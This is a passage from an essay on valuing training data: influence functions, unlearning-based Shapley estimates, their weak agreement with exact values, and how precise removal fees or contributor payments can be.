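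Training with their version of the formula for Adam runs at about 95 percent of normal speed, and its estimates of the effect of single training steps have a correlation above 0.99 with the actual effects. That correlation doesn't measure agreement with retraining. In the test closest to retraining, the researchers removed some reviews from a set of 5,000 film reviews, retrained a small language model on the rest, and measured how accurately it told favourable reviews from unfavourable ones.

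| Share of reviews removed | Lowest-valued removed | Random removal | Highest-valued removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 88.8 | 87.0 | 85.6 |
| 20 percent | 87.2 | 86.8 | 86.1 |
| 30 percent | 86.8 | 86.0 | 85.0 |

The results always fall in the order a good method should give. But when 20 percent of the reviews are removed, the gap between removing the lowest-valued reviews and removing random ones is three of the 872 test reviews. The scores can separate better data from worse, which is much easier than working out what one reviewer is owed.

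### Estimates after training

Other methods start from the finished model. Influence functions estimate how its answer to a question would change if one training example counted for slightly less. They calculate this from the slopes of the model's error on the question and on the example, and from the curvature of the error. Li and colleagues made this practical for a model with 70 billion parameters and 3.8 million training examples, mostly by compressing the stored slopes. In a smaller test, their method compared a thousand questions with 233,000 examples in 7 seconds, while an earlier method took 211 seconds.

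The 3.8 million examples come from fine-tuning, the later stage that teaches a language model to follow instructions. The main stage of training uses far more text, and most of the people who might claim a share wrote that text. For the full 70-billion-parameter model, the researchers judged the method by whether a little more training on the examples it picked out made the model more likely to give the answer in question. They did not retrain a model of that size without those examples.

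Scores for individual documents also leave out how the documents work together. *GRASP* (2026) criticizes methods that add up individual scores for this reason, and tries instead to predict how useful a whole group of documents is. A's and B's overlapping recordings are a small example of this problem.

Ma and colleagues measure the value of a contributor's data through unlearning. The developer makes the finished model unlearn the data and records how much worse it gets, rather than training a model without the data. For a language model with 1.5 billion parameters and a million pieces of text, unlearning took 5.4 minutes, while training took 17.7 hours, nearly 200 times as long.

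Their method can also value one dataset when the developer has lost access to the others. It treats everybody else as a single contributor and averages what the dataset adds when it comes first and when it comes last. C's recordings add 20 when they come first and 30 when they come last, so C's share is 25 instead of the usual 26.67. A and B get 40 each. The three shares add up to 105, which leaves 5 of the model's worth unassigned.

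The estimates agree only weakly with exact Shapley values. Ma and colleagues divided two image collections into ten parts each and used three collections of text for the language model. The rank correlation between the estimates and the exact values was 0.28 and 0.16 on the images and 0.14 on the text. Even at 0.28, one ranking accounts for only about 8 percent of the variation in the other. The estimates were better at predicting how well a model retrained without the data would perform, with a correlation of 0.54 in the expected direction on the text. Ma and colleagues consider the method reliable, which seems generous if it is used to decide what people are paid.

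Measuring value this way is also circular, because any damage the unlearning method does to the model counts as part of C's contribution. The cheap method that leaves the speech model worth 75 would put C's contribution at 35. A developer paying C would lose money because of the damage it caused, while one charging C a fee would profit from it. If the method instead leaves some of C's influence behind, the estimate is too low.

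### How precise a fee or a payment has to be

The precision needed depends on what the money is for. If a fee is only meant to stop people from leaving for too small a reason, a rough figure will do. Suppose erasure could be worth anything from 0 to 60 to C, with every value equally likely. The right fee is 30. A fee that is wrong by some amount e leads to the wrong decision with probability e/60, and each wrong decision wastes e/2 on average. The expected waste is therefore

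e² / 120.

A fee that is off by 6 wastes 0.3, and one that is off by 15 wastes about 1.9. Free removal is off by 30 and wastes 7.5, so a fee that is off by half still prevents three quarters of that waste.

Fairness to the person who pays requires more precision, because a fee that is 15 too high overcharges every C who leaves by 15. The same holds for payments based on contribution. A publisher that receives thousands of separate payments will see the errors cancel out, as long as the payments aren't consistently too high or too low, but someone who pays a single fee bears the full error.

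The developer can sometimes measure the loss after someone leaves. If it retrains when C leaves, it has models trained with and without C's recordings, and needs no additional training to compare them. It could then base the charge on the difference, although C would have had to decide whether to leave without knowing the price. When fifteen people leave in the same month, the comparison measures only their combined effect, and dividing that among them would require training more models.

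Whether one person's contribution can be measured at all depends mostly on its size. To learn the difference between two models within a tolerated error, a developer needs about

2 × (typical variation between runs / tolerated error)²

training runs with the data and as many without it. Take the foundation model worth 1 billion a year to its users, with text from 100 million people whose equal shares come to 10 each. Suppose that luck in training typically changes the model's worth by a tenth of a percent, or 1 million. Measuring one person's 10 to within 2 would take 500 billion training runs with that person's text and another 500 billion without. For an archive that adds 10 million, a single run of each would give an answer that is typically off by about 1.4 million, or 14 percent.

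A developer can therefore put a defensible figure on the loss of a newspaper archive, or of the data from C, who supplied a whole dialect. For a volunteer who supplied one recording in a million, the developer can only measure what a large group of similar recordings adds and divide the result by the number of people in the group. That average would be too low for anyone whose recordings were unusual, and the developer cannot identify those people without studying what each person supplied.
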